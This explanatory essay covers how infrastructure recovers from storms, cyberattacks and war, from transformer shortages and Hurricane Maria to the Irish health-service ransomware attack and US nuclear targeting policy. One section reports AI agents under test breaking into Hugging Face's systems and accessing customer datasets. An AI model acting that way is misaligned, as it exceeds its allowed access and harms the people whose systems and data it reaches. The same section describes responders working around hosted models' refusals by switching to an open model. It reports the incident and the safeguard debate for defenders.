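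He is probably right that purchasing explains part of the delay. Rystad Energy also reports waits of little more than a year for some machines, and the IEA recommends long-term contracts and standard purchasing procedures. But better purchasing would not create enough factory capacity for everyone. Officials at nearly all the companies GAO interviewed had seen waits lengthen significantly, and some manufacturers had stopped taking orders. A sensible company would approve more suppliers before an emergency, when it has time to test their work.

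### Sharing spares and building reserves

Companies can share spares instead of each buying its own. Suppose 20 companies use the same design, and each has a 5% chance of needing a replacement in a given year. If the failures are independent, three shared spares will be enough in about 98% of years. The companies save the cost of 17 machines.

The calculation fails if one storm destroys six transformers. Companies can share spares only if their transformers are interchangeable. The United States has several sharing schemes, including the Spare Transformer Equipment Program, whose members commit to selling one another spares after a terrorist attack. But small companies may lack the staff to take part. In 2023, GAO asked the Department of Energy to plan how it would help them join, and in May 2026 GAO still listed that recommendation as open.

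A national stockpile would have similar problems on a larger scale. It would need many designs, several storage sites and a way to decide which company gets a machine when two need it. Industry officials also told GAO that government purchases could lengthen the wait for other buyers. The Department of Energy concluded in 2017 that it should support voluntary industry schemes instead.

Some smaller companies suggested a federal reserve of mobile substations, which are transformers and other equipment on trailers. These could supply some customers while a company waits for a permanent replacement, but they can differ greatly from the equipment they temporarily replace, so they would not suit every site.

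In 2024, NIAC proposed a "virtual reserve". Utility Dive explains that the government would promise to buy transformers if orders fell so far that production dropped below a set level. Manufacturers could then build factories with less fear of a slump. The government might later sell those transformers when they were scarce. While order books are full, though, it would buy nothing and have no spares to send to a damaged substation. The proposal could therefore shorten future waits, but companies would still need physical spares in the meantime.

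### Standard designs and new factories

Standard designs would make every spare more useful. If ten substations could use the same machine, a company could keep one spare for all of them, and manufacturers could build several machines from the same drawings. But companies told GAO that full standardisation would be very expensive and could mean rebuilding parts of the grid. A defect in a common design could also affect every machine at once.

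The Department of Energy is trying less drastic measures, such as identifying parts that can replace one another. In May 2026 it told GAO that it was developing a website to share this information with power companies, but gave no completion date. Pereira also describes work on flexible transformers that could work at more than one kind of site. The department has chosen nine projects to develop new types of transformer, with over $20 million in federal funding, only as much as two of the most expensive large transformers cost.

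Manufacturers have committed far more to factories, nearly $2 billion in North America since 2023 according to POWER Magazine. One large-transformer plant should begin production in early 2027, and a bigger one should open by 2028. In September 2026 Hitachi announced another American plant, which will double its US production of small and medium-sized power transformers (Walton (2026), in *Hitachi to double US production of small and medium-sized power transformers*). Only the largest transformers in the plant's range would count as large by GAO's definition.

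These factories will also need trained workers and a special electrical steel that few companies make. GAO reported that many transformer factories are in fairly remote places and that few colleges teach the relevant skills. Long-term contracts would make it less risky for manufacturers to train workers and for steelmakers to expand.

### Smaller transformers

Distribution transformers are the smaller machines on poles or in street cabinets that supply homes and businesses. The United States has between 60 and 80 million of them, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Electricity Distribution Transformers* (2026). Losing one affects far fewer people than losing a large power transformer, and crews can bring a replacement on an ordinary truck. Repairs are difficult after a storm because crews need so many replacements. In 2005, Hurricane Katrina damaged 10,000 distribution transformers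 and 30,000 poles at one Mississippi company.

Power companies typically have access to hundreds of spare transformers, and a storm like Katrina can exhaust that supply. After Hurricane Helene in 2024, a cooperative that keeps about 10,000 transformers in five places shipped several hundred in the first few days. Pooling works well for smaller storms, but the cooperative's whole stock would only just have met the needs of one Mississippi power company after Katrina.

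Distribution transformers became scarce even without a disaster. A company told GAO that the price of one small model rose from about $5,700 in 2020 to at least $22,000 in early 2023. Another company's waits for several sizes rose from an average of ten months to between one and seven years. Distribution transformers vary less than large transformers, but Pereira counts over 80,000 configurations, which makes mass production harder.

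Supply has since improved. The Congressional Research Service cites a February 2024 report that waits for distribution transformers had quadrupled to two years, and an industry estimate that they had fallen to 30 weeks by the second quarter of 2025. Tuddenham and Trapnell both reported in November 2026 that waits for transformers had quadrupled to more than two years. This closely resembles the 2024 figure, so it may be out of date for distribution transformers, but two years or more is still realistic for large transformers.

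### Borrowing crews

A power company with plenty of spare parts still needs people to install them. Few companies employ enough line workers to handle their worst storm, because most of those workers would have nothing to do in an ordinary week. Instead, they rely on mutual aid, in which power companies lend one another crews.

American companies usually sign mutual-aid agreements years in advance. When a storm approaches, a company tells a regional group how many workers it needs, and the group finds members that can spare them. The company that receives help pays for wages, travel and lodging. It also has to give the visitors safety briefings, fuel and parts, and often a guide who knows the local lines.

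Borrowed repair crews help much more if they arrive early. In the earlier pump example, mechanics who doubled the repair rate from the first day would cut the loss from 500 pump-days to 250. If they arrived after five days, half the pumps would already be working, and the total loss would be about 438 pump-days. Companies therefore often move crews close to a hurricane's expected path before it makes landfall.

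Mutual aid worked on a large scale when Hurricane Irma cut power to about 6.7 million customers in Florida in September 2017. Around 60,000 workers from across the United States and Canada joined the response, and nearly everyone had power again within about ten days. Recovery would be harder if an event damaged many regions at once, because companies cannot lend crews they need themselves. Agreements with more distant companies reduce that risk, but their crews take longer to arrive.

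### Puerto Rico after Hurricane Maria

Hurricane Maria struck Puerto Rico on 20 September 2017, ten days after Irma reached Florida, and cut off power to all of the island's roughly 1.5 million electricity customers. By the end of December, about 55% had power again. The last customers whose buildings could safely receive power got it back in August 2018, about 11 months after the storm.

Puerto Rico's public power company, PREPA, had neglected maintenance for years and had filed for bankruptcy in July 2017. Hurricane Maria then knocked down power lines across steep, forested mountains. Blocked roads and dead telephones slowed the damage survey, and until it was done, managers could not know which parts to order or where to send crews.

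Parts then ran short. Repairs after Hurricanes Harvey and Irma had already used up much of the stock on the mainland, and anything bulky had to come by sea. The US Army Corps of Engineers, which the federal government asked to help rebuild the grid, had to order tens of thousands of poles. In January 2018 federal officials found badly needed parts in a PREPA warehouse. PREPA denied hoarding them, but crews cannot use parts they do not know about. A shared inventory could have prevented this without any extra purchases.

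Contracts also delayed the crews. PREPA did not ask mainland power companies for mutual aid until the end of October. It had instead given a contract worth up to $300 million to Whitefish Energy, a Montana firm that had two full-time employees when the storm struck. Whitefish brought in hundreds of workers through subcontractors and repaired some important lines. PREPA cancelled the contract after heavy criticism, and in November Whitefish stopped work for a time, saying PREPA owed it $83 million.

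These shortages made one another worse. Extra crews could do little without poles, and poles at the port were useless until trucks and crews could take them into the mountains. The months of delay that each shortage added therefore can't be separated. The comparison with Florida suggests that contracts mattered, but Florida also had less severe damage, a solvent power industry and roads to the rest of the country, so Puerto Rico would have needed much longer even with perfect contracts.

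Kishore and colleagues surveyed 3,299 households for *Mortality in Puerto Rico after Hurricane Maria* (2018) and found that they went without electricity for an average of 84 days between the storm and the end of December 2017. Relatives attributed about a third of the deaths after the storm to delayed or interrupted medical care. The survey could not separate the effects of power cuts, blocked roads and closed clinics. Island authorities can prepare by storing poles and wire locally and agreeing on prices and payment terms before the hurricane season.

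### Ukraine's energy repair workers

Crews in Puerto Rico could expect a repaired line to last until the next storm, but in Ukraine, Russian forces have repeatedly struck the same energy facilities and killed some of the people who repair them. Ukrenergo, the state grid operator, told the Kyiv Independent that strikes had killed 13 of its workers at their workplaces between the start of the full-scale invasion and January 2026 (*'They don't consider their work heroic'*, 2026). That count excludes accidents and workers at other companies.

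Accidents also kill repair workers. Four people died in Kyiv in about a month that winter while dealing with the effects of Russian attacks. Oleksii Brekht, who chaired Ukrenergo's management board and had worked there for 24 years, was electrocuted at a substation. A rescuer fell 20 metres during emergency repairs at a power facility, and a municipal heating worker died while unloading generator equipment. The fourth, a 60-year-old mechanic, died on a call at an apartment building, and investigators had not yet established why.

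The city's military administration linked these deaths to the workload and the weather, though nobody has shown that tiredness caused them. Crews from DTEK, Ukraine's largest private energy company, spent 12 to 15 hours outside at a time, and temperatures on some days fell below −20°C. They stopped every 30 to 40 minutes to warm their hands and legs. Ukrenergo said its workers also had to take shelter or leave the site during air alerts, because Russia was deliberately targeting skilled repair staff. These pauses lengthen each job, as the firefighters' precautions do.

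The work continued largely because other regions sent help. DTEK added 12 crews to the 60 it had in Kyiv, and specialists came from at least nine other cities. In late January, more than 180 teams of power engineers, utility workers and railway workers were working around the clock. The extra crews let the city make more repairs and could give tired workers some rest, but their home regions had fewer people left to deal with damage.

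## Restoring computers and control systems

Power plants, waterworks and hospitals depend on office computers, which hold bills and patient records, and on control systems, which open valves and start machines. An attacker who disables these can stop a service without damaging turbines, pumps or other heavy equipment. Repairs can be quick, because a technician can copy software in minutes, whereas a factory may need years to deliver a transformer. But repairs can also take months, as they did in Ireland's health service after an attack in 2021.

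### What a digital recovery needs

Suppose an attacker wipes the computers at a town's waterworks. The pumps still work, so staff drive out and run them by hand. Meanwhile, technicians disconnect the network to prevent further damage and replace any computers that no longer start. They reload the software and each pump's settings from a backup. They also issue new passwords, because the attacker may know the old ones, and test each machine before reconnecting it.

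The town needs working hardware, clean copies of its data, accounts it can trust, skilled people, and a way to supply water in the meantime. A gap in any of these can delay the rest. Without a copy of the pump settings, an engineer has to work them out again from drawings and memory. If only one engineer knows how the control software fits together, the recovery depends on that person.

This work differs from storm repairs because technicians need to know they can trust the machines. A line worker can see that a new pole is standing, but a computer that seems to work may still be under the attacker's control. Technicians often switch off even machines that seem healthy and check them before anyone uses them again. This makes the outage larger at first, but it can keep them from having to repeat the whole repair.

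### The attacks on Polish energy sites

On 29 December 2025, during cold, snowy weather, attackers hit at least 30 wind and solar farms in Poland, a manufacturing company, and a plant that supplies heat to nearly half a million customers. *Energy Sector Incident Report*, published a month later by CERT Polska, the national computer emergency response team, describes the attacks as purely destructive.

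The attackers damaged the equipment that lets the companies running the local grids remotely monitor and control each farm's grid connection, so the farms lost contact with those companies. The farms kept generating electricity because generation did not depend on that link. CERT Polska warned that the attackers had enough access that they might have been able to interrupt generation too. Analyses indicated that the Polish grid would have stayed stable that day even if all 30 farms had stopped.

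Heat from the large plant kept flowing for a different reason. Its security software detected the destructive program and blocked it.

The attack did disrupt a smaller plant, which heats the homes of about 50,000 people. CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident*, published in August 2026, revealed that the attack had stopped the plant's steam turbine and water treatment system. The operators reacted quickly, the outage was short, and no customer lost heat or electricity. In January, the Polish government had announced in *Poland stops cyberattacks on energy infrastructure* (2026) that there was "no blackout or other negative consequences", which was true for customers but not for the plant.

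The operators got the smaller plant running again by resetting the affected controllers to their factory settings and reloading saved copies of their control programs. This shortened the outage but erased the controllers' records of the attack, which the manufacturer confirmed nobody could recover. The investigation took more than three months. A plant with spare controllers could install those and keep the originals for investigators. CERT Polska also recommends that operators collect some of these records in a central place.

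The operators did not know at first that they were repairing the effects of an attack. Contractors were doing maintenance at the time, so the plant assumed one of them had made a mistake, and it reported the stoppage only for information. CERT Polska treated it as a possible attack because it knew of the other attacks. The attackers still had access when the repairs began and might have undone them. CERT Polska therefore wants operators to report unexplained failures as well as confirmed attacks.

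CERT Polska judged that some of the damage was meant to slow repairs, and at least one device at the smaller plant would not start even after a reset. Manufacturing Business Technology's *Poland Energy Sector Cyber Incident Highlights OT and ICS Security Gaps* carries a warning from CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, that attacks can permanently damage some control devices. CISA advises operators to allow for this in their response plans. Controllers are much easier to stock than large power transformers, so keeping a few spares is realistic. However, someone still has to install them, and the grid connections of wind and solar farms usually have no staff on site.

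### Restoring power by hand in Ukraine

Ten years earlier, attackers did cause a blackout. On 23 December 2015 they cut power to nearly 250,000 homes and businesses in western Ukraine, according to E&E News, an American energy publication. They also disabled some of the digital controls that operators needed to restore power remotely. But the substations still had manual controls from the Soviet era, so crews drove out and turned the power back on by hand within six hours.

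The computers took longer to restore than the electricity. The power companies kept running their grids with limited automation after every customer had power again. On a resilience curve, the event would have ended within six hours, although the companies would have been less able to cope with another fault for some time afterwards.

Manual operation works only if the equipment allows it and enough people know how to use it. As with the village pumps, half as many crews take twice as long. A company that removes its manual switches, or employs fewer field staff because remote control has made them seem unnecessary, loses some of its ability to operate manually, and may not notice until the remote control fails.

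### Ireland's health service in 2021

Hospitals that lose their computers can't restore normal service by hand in a few hours. On 14 May 2021, criminals attacked Ireland's Health Service Executive (HSE), which runs the country's public health services, with ransomware. This software scrambles files so that nobody can read them without a digital key, which the attackers offer to sell. To stop it from spreading, the HSE shut down its whole network, including parts the ransomware had not reached.

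PwC's *Conti cyber attack on the HSE* (2021), a review commissioned by the HSE's board, reports that staff lost access to patient records, laboratory systems, email and networked telephones, and turned to paper, mobile phones and fax machines. More than half of the country's hospitals cancelled at least some outpatient appointments. Radiotherapy stopped at five centres, and the HSE arranged treatment for urgent patients at private hospitals. Radiology departments could still take X-rays but could not look up older images or send new ones to another hospital.

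The dates below come from PwC and from *Financial impact of cyber security attack* (2022), an examination by Ireland's state auditor, the Comptroller and Auditor General.

| Date in 2021 | Days since the attack | Progress |
|---|---|---|
| 14 May | 0 | The HSE shuts down its network |
| 21 May | 7 | The HSE has a key that works |
| 24 May | 10 | Staff begin to unscramble and restore systems securely |
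| 14 June | 31 | 47% of servers and 51% of applications are back |
| 21 September | 130 | All servers and 99% of applications are back |

The recovery slowed as it went on, whereas a black start tends to speed up. If servers came back at a steady rate between these dates, and none before 24 May, the total loss equaled about 52 days with every server down. This is only a rough measure of the harm to patients, since a laboratory system matters more to them than a payroll system.

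The Comptroller and Auditor General compares the 130 days with an average of 70 days in an IBM study of 550 organisations that had suffered data breaches. The comparison may be unfair, because few of those organisations are likely to have been as large as the HSE, which had over 70,000 devices at about 4,000 locations.

### What made the Irish recovery slow

The recovery would probably have taken much longer if the criminals had not released the decryption key. They did so about a week after the attack, even though the HSE had refused to pay the ransom of almost $20 million. The security firm Mandiant checked that the key worked and used it to build a new tool. Staff then had to load this tool onto each device, with help from the Irish army and others.

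A shortage of staff probably slowed the recovery. The HSE had about 350 computer staff, or one for every 200 devices, and only about 15 of them worked on security. In the first days they also had no list of which clinical systems to restore first, so they could not concentrate on the most urgent ones. Such a list takes little work to write in advance, and PwC advises every organisation to have one.

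Checking for traces of the attackers also took time. Affected hospitals that ran their own networks restored them in three stages, first with no internet connection, then with a limited one and finally with normal access. Some of these hospitals had little damage to their own computers but still could not use the national systems they relied on. The Department of Health blocked the attack on its own network but needed six days to restore email and a month to reconnect to the government's shared services.

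PwC judged that services that still used paper records coped best. Elsewhere, staff who switched to paper worked more slowly, and without automatic prompts they may have failed to record some information. They also gave some patients temporary record numbers, which others later had to match to the right files. Once the computers were back, staff had to type in what they had written by hand. The HSE reported that some data was lost for good.

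PwC recommends that the HSE modernise its computers rather than return to paper, and build in ways to keep working when the computers fail. It also advises other organisations to plan for a total loss of computers lasting up to several weeks. A hospital could, for example, keep printed forms with the same questions as the screen, to replace the missing prompts.

### What the attack cost

Because of the attack, the HSE spent €37 million on running costs and €14 million on equipment and other capital items in 2021, and about €4.4 million more on running costs in 2022. These sums exclude costs at hospitals that other organisations run for the public system, and the time staff spent keeping paper records and typing them in afterwards. The Comptroller and Auditor General concluded that nobody had worked out the full cost.

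The HSE initially estimated that the security improvements PwC recommended would cost much more, almost €657 million over seven years. PwC found that the HSE's systems were old and frail after years of underinvestment, so much of this work would have been needed even without the attack. By June 2022, the HSE had fully carried out three of PwC's 83 main recommendations, though it said that many would take years.

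The harm to patients is harder to count because Covid-19 also led to many cancelled appointments in the same months, and the auditor could not separate those from the cancellations caused by the attack.

### Offline and tested backups

Before it had the key, the HSE tried to restore its systems from backups. It found that this would take much longer than using the key, because most of the backups were on disks or tapes and there were so many systems. PwC also found that the HSE copied its backups to offline tape only periodically, so without the key it was "highly likely" that some of the backup data would have stayed encrypted.

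A backup on the same network as the original can be lost in the same attack, which is a common-cause failure. An attacker on the network can't reach an offline copy, such as a tape on a shelf, but the copy goes out of date. A hospital that makes an offline copy once a month can lose up to a month of records, while a nightly copy limits the loss to a day. Attackers may also have been inside a system for some time before anyone notices, so it is safer to keep several older copies as well as the newest.

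A backup that nobody has tried to restore may fail when it is needed, like the untested second fuel at some American power plants. A file may be damaged, or the copy may leave out the system that checks passwords, without which nobody can log in. PwC also wants organisations to check that they can restore all their systems to the same moment. If a hospital restores its appointments up to Friday but its laboratory results only up to the previous Monday, doctors will be missing results for patients they have already seen.

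Testing also shows how long a recovery will take. If a hospital group has 500 terabytes of data and its equipment can restore 10 terabytes a day, restoring even a perfect backup will take 50 days. Managers who know this can buy faster equipment or decide which 20 terabytes the hospitals need in the first two days. A 2019 internal audit found that the HSE lacked a standard approach to backup and recovery across its data centres and had not finished its national policy.

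### How Hugging Face responded to an AI intrusion

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, an American company that hosts AI models and datasets. The attack did little damage compared with the Irish one. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes Hugging Face's later finding that the agents had accessed only five customer datasets, which seemed to be connected with the test they were taking. But the responders could not be confident in their repairs until they had worked out what the agents had touched.

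According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company closed the weakness, rebuilt the affected machines, and cancelled and replaced the stolen credentials (the passwords and digital keys that give access to a system). It then began replacing other credentials as a precaution and checked that nobody had tampered with the software it publishes. On 20 July OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel some credentials that OpenAI had found during its own investigation. Hugging Face had already cancelled them, according to Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026).

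The record of the intrusion contained more than 17,000 events, and the team wanted AI to help analyse them. It first tried hosted models, which developers run on their own computers and customers use over the internet. The analysis required submitting many real attack commands, and the developers' safeguards blocked the requests. Forlini (2026) reported in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* that the models were Anthropic's Opus and Fable.

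The team turned to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, meaning that anyone can download and run it. Hugging Face ran it on its own machines, which kept the attack data and the stolen credentials inside the company. Hugging Face says the work took hours instead of the usual days.

The refusals delayed the analysis but did not stop it, because Hugging Face had a substitute model and the staff and computers to run it. An organisation without these would have had to read the records by hand or hire help. Hugging Face advises defenders to choose a model they can run themselves and check it before they need it.

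### Why the hosted models refused

The safeguards exist because the same answer can help an attacker or a defender. Anthropic's *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude* describes two kinds of request that the company blocks: those with almost no legitimate use, such as writing ransomware, and those that are also part of honest security work, such as exploiting a software weakness. An incident responder who pastes in an attacker's commands can look much like an attacker who wants to improve them, and Hugging Face complained that the safeguards could not distinguish between the two.

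The break-in illustrates why developers want such limits. OpenAI's *Hugging Face model evaluation security incident* states that, for the test, the company had made its models less likely to refuse cyber tasks. The attack shows what such models can do with weaker safeguards, although it does not prove that normal safeguards would have prevented it.

Hugging Face wrote in its disclosure that the episode was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models". Clem Delangue, the company's head, took a harder line. He told Fortune that defenders in the middle of an incident cannot have tools that refuse to examine malicious files or that get their accounts flagged (Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*). His business depends on open models, so he has a commercial interest in the argument. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, argued that there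 was no reason to limit American models on tasks that Chinese models perform freely.

Sacks's argument is strongest if attackers can get equally good help elsewhere, because the safeguards then mainly hold back defenders. It is weaker if the best hosted models are well ahead of the open ones, because restricting them still denies attackers useful help. In either case, developers can give known defenders more access without giving it to everyone. Diana Kelley, Noma Security's security chief, blamed the lack of a verified way for responders to get past the safeguards, rather than the safeguards themselves (SecureWorld's *When AI Guardrails Cut Both Ways*).

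Developers have since moved in this direction. OpenAI brought Hugging Face into its trusted access programme after the attack, according to SecurityBrief. In October 2026 Anthropic introduced three levels of access for verified security professionals, according to its *Real-time cyber safeguards*. These programmes are most useful to people who join before an emergency. Approval may not lift every restriction, so members should also test whether the model will accept the kind of data they would have to submit.

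### Relying on outside AI during an emergency

A hosted model can also become completely unavailable. In June 2026, days after Anthropic released Fable 5, the US government barred foreign nationals from using it and a related model, Mythos 5. Anthropic complied by cutting off all its customers, according to Lawfare. Nearly 150 security leaders signed a letter asking the government to reverse the decision (Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026)). Access to Fable had returned by July, when Hugging Face tried to use it, but an organisation recovering from an attack in mid-June would have had to manage without it.

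Restrictions on foreign models could also remove the fallback. Sherman (2026) points out in *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence* that a ban on Chinese models would have left Hugging Face with only the American models that had refused. He accepts that a Chinese model could contain hidden flaws. Running a model on an isolated machine reduces the risk of it leaking data, but its analysis could still be wrong, so responders need to check important findings against the original records.

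Hosted models also depend on electricity, an internet connection and a working account, any of which may be missing after an attack. This is another form of recovery coupling. An organisation can avoid some of it by running a model on its own machines, if they are separate from the damaged network and have backup power.

A small waterworks may not be able to afford suitable computers or the staff to run them. It could arrange in advance to use the computers and staff of a security firm or a national response team. PwC recommends standing contracts for other kinds of outside help, so that specialists can start work at once. The waterworks would still need its own staff to run the pumps by hand until the specialists finished.

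## Attempts in war to prevent recovery

Repair crews in a war often can't lock the attacker out before they rebuild, as technicians can after a cyberattack on a waterworks, because bombers may return to a plant that the crews have just repaired. Some governments have tried to do damage faster than an enemy could repair it, and in the 1970s the United States planned to delay the Soviet Union's recovery from a nuclear war.

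An attack on a society's ability to recover might keep factories and power plants out of action during the war, or it might leave the society unable to rebuild afterwards. Germany in the Second World War and Ukraine today provide good evidence about the effect during a war, but there is very little evidence about the effect on rebuilding afterwards.

### German industry under Allied bombing

Allied aircraft dropped almost 2.7 million tons of bombs in the European war. The United States Strategic Bombing Survey (1945) sent investigators into Germany to find out what the bombing had achieved. They inspected several hundred factories and towns, questioned thousands of people, and collected industrial records.

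| Industry or service | Before the main raids | After heavy raids | Later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ball bearings, at the main centre | Normal output | 35% of normal, September 1943 | Back to normal by autumn 1944 |
| Fighter aircraft | 1,050 of the two main types, July 1943 | 560 of the same types, December 1943 | 3,375 of all types, September 1944 |
| Synthetic oil | 316,000 tons a month, spring 1944 | 17,000 tons, September 1944 | Small, partial recovery |
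| Rail freight | 900,000 wagons a week, August 1944 | 214,000, early March 1945 | Too disorganised to count |

The Survey found no evidence that the attacks on Germany's ball-bearing industry had any measurable effect on essential war production. The industry had looked like a single point of failure because nearly every machine needs bearings, and plants around one town made about half of Germany's. But the raids damaged buildings much more than the machines inside them, and the bombers did not return for four months. The government gave one official unlimited power to requisition workers and materials, and he spread production over more places. Engineers redesigned equipment to use other types of bearing, and factories drew on large stocks in the meantime.

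Aircraft factories recovered even faster. In late February 1944 and the weeks that followed, bombers hit every known aircraft plant in Germany, yet the German air force accepted more planes in March than in January. It accepted 39,807 in all of 1944, compared with 15,596 in 1942, before the raids on these plants began. Managers had split production into small units and brought idle machines into use. They may have sacrificed quality and spare parts to do it, though witnesses disagreed.

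The extra planes did Germany little good. Only a minority ever appeared in combat, and the Survey could not establish what happened to the rest. Some may have been grounded for lack of fuel or pilots, and some may have existed only in inflated production figures. The recovery of the factories did not restore the air force, which also needed fuel and pilots.

### Spare capacity

German industry could absorb so much damage partly because it had been working well below capacity. Many factories ran only one shift a day, and the country had more machines than it was using. It also had enough workers, many of them forced laborers from abroad, to assign large numbers to repairs and clearing rubble without losing much essential production.

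The output a country loses to bombing depends partly on the spare capacity of its surviving factories, so a count of destroyed factories is not enough to estimate the loss. Suppose a country has ten identical factories that each run one shift, and bombs destroy six. If the remaining four add a second shift, output falls by only 20%. If all ten had already been running two shifts, the same raid would cut output by 60%.

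Before the autumn of 1944, raids on German cities had a similarly limited effect on industry. In ten cities that the Survey studied closely, production dropped moderately after a raid and largely recovered within a few weeks. The effect on people was much worse, and figures for factory output leave out nearly all of it. By the Survey's minimum estimate, air attacks over the whole war killed 305,000 people in Germany and made 7.5 million homeless.

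### Where repair fell behind

In 1944 bombing began to outpace repairs, first in the oil industry. Germany's synthetic oil plants, which made fuel from coal, were so large and complex that managers could not easily disperse them as they had aircraft factories. The government assigned up to 350,000 people to repair, disperse and rebuild the plants, but the plants' production still fell by about 95% between the spring and September.

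Crews had the largest plant partly running about ten days after the first raid in May 1944, and at 75% of capacity by early July. Later recoveries reached only 53% and then 35% in July, 28% in November and 15% in January. Crews could still restart the plant quickly, twice within three days in July, but they never had long enough to finish repairs. German workers had a saying, "Today we have finished rebuilding the plants and tomorrow the bombers will come again." The plant averaged 9% of capacity from the first raid to the end of the war.

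German crews kept the repair rate high, but by the spring of 1944 their air force could no longer keep the damage rate down.

Transport failed next, and its failure held back repairs to everything else. Trains carried the coal that powered German industry, and locomotives also burned coal. The railway's own coal stocks fell from 18 days' supply in October 1944 to four and a half in February 1945, and by March some locomotives in southern Germany stood idle for lack of fuel. This resembles Danziger and Barabási's "catch 22", although continuing raids also kept the railways from recovering.

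A factory split among ten villages is hard to destroy, but it needs trains or trucks to bring its parts together. The Survey concluded that dispersal brought some relief at first but later added to the transport problems. Precautions against a direct hit can therefore increase recovery coupling. One answer is to give each scattered workshop its own stock of parts and more than one delivery route.

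Even the threat of a raid reduced production. In 1943, air-raid alerts cut steel output in the Ruhr, Germany's main industrial region, more than the bombs did, according to records that steelmakers had to keep. Ukrainian firefighters face the same trade-off between safety and work when they stop to take shelter.

### How much the bombing explains

The Survey judged Allied air power decisive in western Europe, but its evidence cannot isolate the effect of bombing on the final collapse because Allied armies were closing in at the same time. Monthly steel output in Germany and the countries it occupied fell by about 1.6 million tons between July and December 1944, and nearly a third of that loss came from territory Germany had lost. The Survey also warned against assuming that what worked or failed in Europe would do the same elsewhere.

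The bombing also did not stop Germany from recovering later. West German industrial output had passed its prewar level by about 1950, with the raids over and American aid coming in. The Allies had mainly been trying to win the war, not to prevent a later recovery. The bombing is therefore fairly good evidence that an attacker can overwhelm repair for a while, but weak evidence about whether an attacker could prevent a society from ever rebuilding.

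### Soviet recovery as a nuclear target

American planners in the 1970s wanted to influence what happened after a war. Until then, the declared policy was "assured destruction", which meant deterring the Soviet Union by threatening to kill about a third of its people and destroy 70% of the industry that supported its war effort. In January 1974 President Nixon approved National Security Decision Memorandum 242 (NSDM-242). Under this new policy, if a nuclear war could not be kept limited, the United States would try to come out with more power than its enemy.

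The Office of the Secretary of Defense's *Policy Guidance for the Employment of Nuclear Weapons* (1974) called for destroying enough of the enemy's critical economic and military resources to "prolong markedly" its postwar recovery. The guidance applied to China as well as the Soviet Union.

A Defense Department report of August 1977 records the reasoning behind the policy. President Carter received it with a covering memo from his national security adviser, Brzezinski, titled *Secretary Brown's Response to Questions on Our Nuclear War Procedures and Doctrine*. The officials who devised the policy thought that Soviet leaders cared more about their country's power after a war than about any particular number of deaths. They also doubted that the United States could match the Soviet Union in killing civilians, because more Americans lived in cities. A 1972 calculation put the deaths in an all-out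 exchange at 123 million Americans and 82 million Soviet citizens, and Soviet civil defence might reduce the Soviet deaths further. The officials also objected on moral grounds to a strategy that emphasised killing non-combatants.

Some members of the group doubted that the new targets would deter the Soviet Union any better, or that the change would make much difference in practice. They were right about the second point. The first war plan under the new policy reduced expected Soviet deaths by only about 2%, because people live around the industries and institutions it still targeted. The Office of the Secretary of Defense's *NSDM 242 Targeting Study* (1975) noted that the policy no longer made population "per se" an objective, which would reduce the "moral onus" on American doctrine, but acknowledged that the deaths would still be substantial.

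### Doubts about the policy

The United States adopted the policy before anyone had worked out how the Soviet Union would recover. More than three years later, in the papers that Brzezinski forwarded in 1977, the Joint Chiefs of Staff (the heads of the armed services) supported the policy but asked for better intelligence to make "recovery forecasting" possible. They also wanted a way to compare how the two countries would recover.

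A review the next year was more critical. Carter had asked for it, and Harold Brown, his secretary of defense, sent him the findings in *Nuclear Targeting Policy Review* (Brown 1978). The Defense Department's reviewers found that impeding Soviet recovery had the highest priority of all the aims in a general war. They were sure the planned attacks would sharply reduce Soviet output, but it was "not clear" to them that the attacks would slow recovery in the long term. They also had "no confidence" that the Soviet Union would take longer to recover than the United States if both sides launched massive strikes.

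The reviewers distinguished between output and recovery. A planner can estimate the immediate drop in output by adding up destroyed factories, but the speed of recovery depends heavily on who and what is left. The reviewers pointed out that sheltering skilled workers could make an important difference.

Brown told Carter that the government had a "limited understanding of the recovery process itself". The reviewers understood even less about China. *Nuclear Targeting Policy*, another declassified copy of their summary, calls the way planners assigned value to Chinese targets "quite arbitrary" and says that threats to industry were unlikely to deter a mainly agrarian country.

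One alternative they offered would have kept the threat to Soviet industry but redefined the goal of impeding recovery. Censors have removed part of the new definition from the public copy. Brown recommended that the National Security Council reconsider how far the policy on Soviet industry should change. The review eventually produced Presidential Directive 59, according to the National Security Archive, a research group that collects declassified documents. Carter signed it in July 1980 to give presidents more flexibility in planning and fighting a nuclear war.

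The planners wrote these documents in secret for the president and had little reason to exaggerate their ignorance. The documents are therefore unusually good evidence of what the planners knew, but they can't establish what the attacks would have done.

### Why nobody could forecast national recovery

The Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress on science, published a similar conclusion in 1979. Its report, *The Effects of Nuclear War*, includes a hypothetical attack that destroys 73% of the Soviet Union's oil-refining capacity. The report predicts a crisis economy, a fall in living standards "from austere to grim", and a setback of many years, but also that the country could recover slowly and steadily, perhaps much as countries did after the Second World War.

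Government choices would affect the speed of recovery. Fear of another attack would probably lead the Soviet government to divert resources from rebuilding to underground refineries. It might also accept more radiation exposure among workers to restart production sooner. According to the report, the United States could perhaps rebuild to use less oil than before, but the Soviet Union would struggle to do so because much of its oil already went to necessities. These are informed judgements, and the report includes no estimate of how many years recovery would take.

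An appendix to *The Effects of Nuclear War* explains why such a calculation could not be made. It summarises studies by the Defense Department and other agencies, which estimated deaths and damage. National survival and recovery would have been more meaningful measures, but the questions about them had "as yet not even been properly formulated for analysis".

Even the immediate deaths were hard to estimate. For one class of attack on military and economic targets, the studies predicted that between 35% and 77% of Americans would die if nobody evacuated the cities. The differences came mostly from assumptions about the attack and about how many people would reach good shelter. A forecast of recovery would be even more uncertain because it would have to start from that range.

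The appendix asks whether people would react as the computer models assumed, and how quickly survivors could adapt to an unfamiliar society. An engineer's decision to leave a power plant and look for her family, for example, is much harder to model than the time needed to repair the plant.

Substitution is also hard to foresee. Before the war, few people would have predicted how many German machines could run on a different kind of bearing. Recovery coupling is uncertain too, because nobody has measured most of the links between repairs. The agencies' studies also assumed that each side would attack only once, although the appendix described a longer war as more likely.

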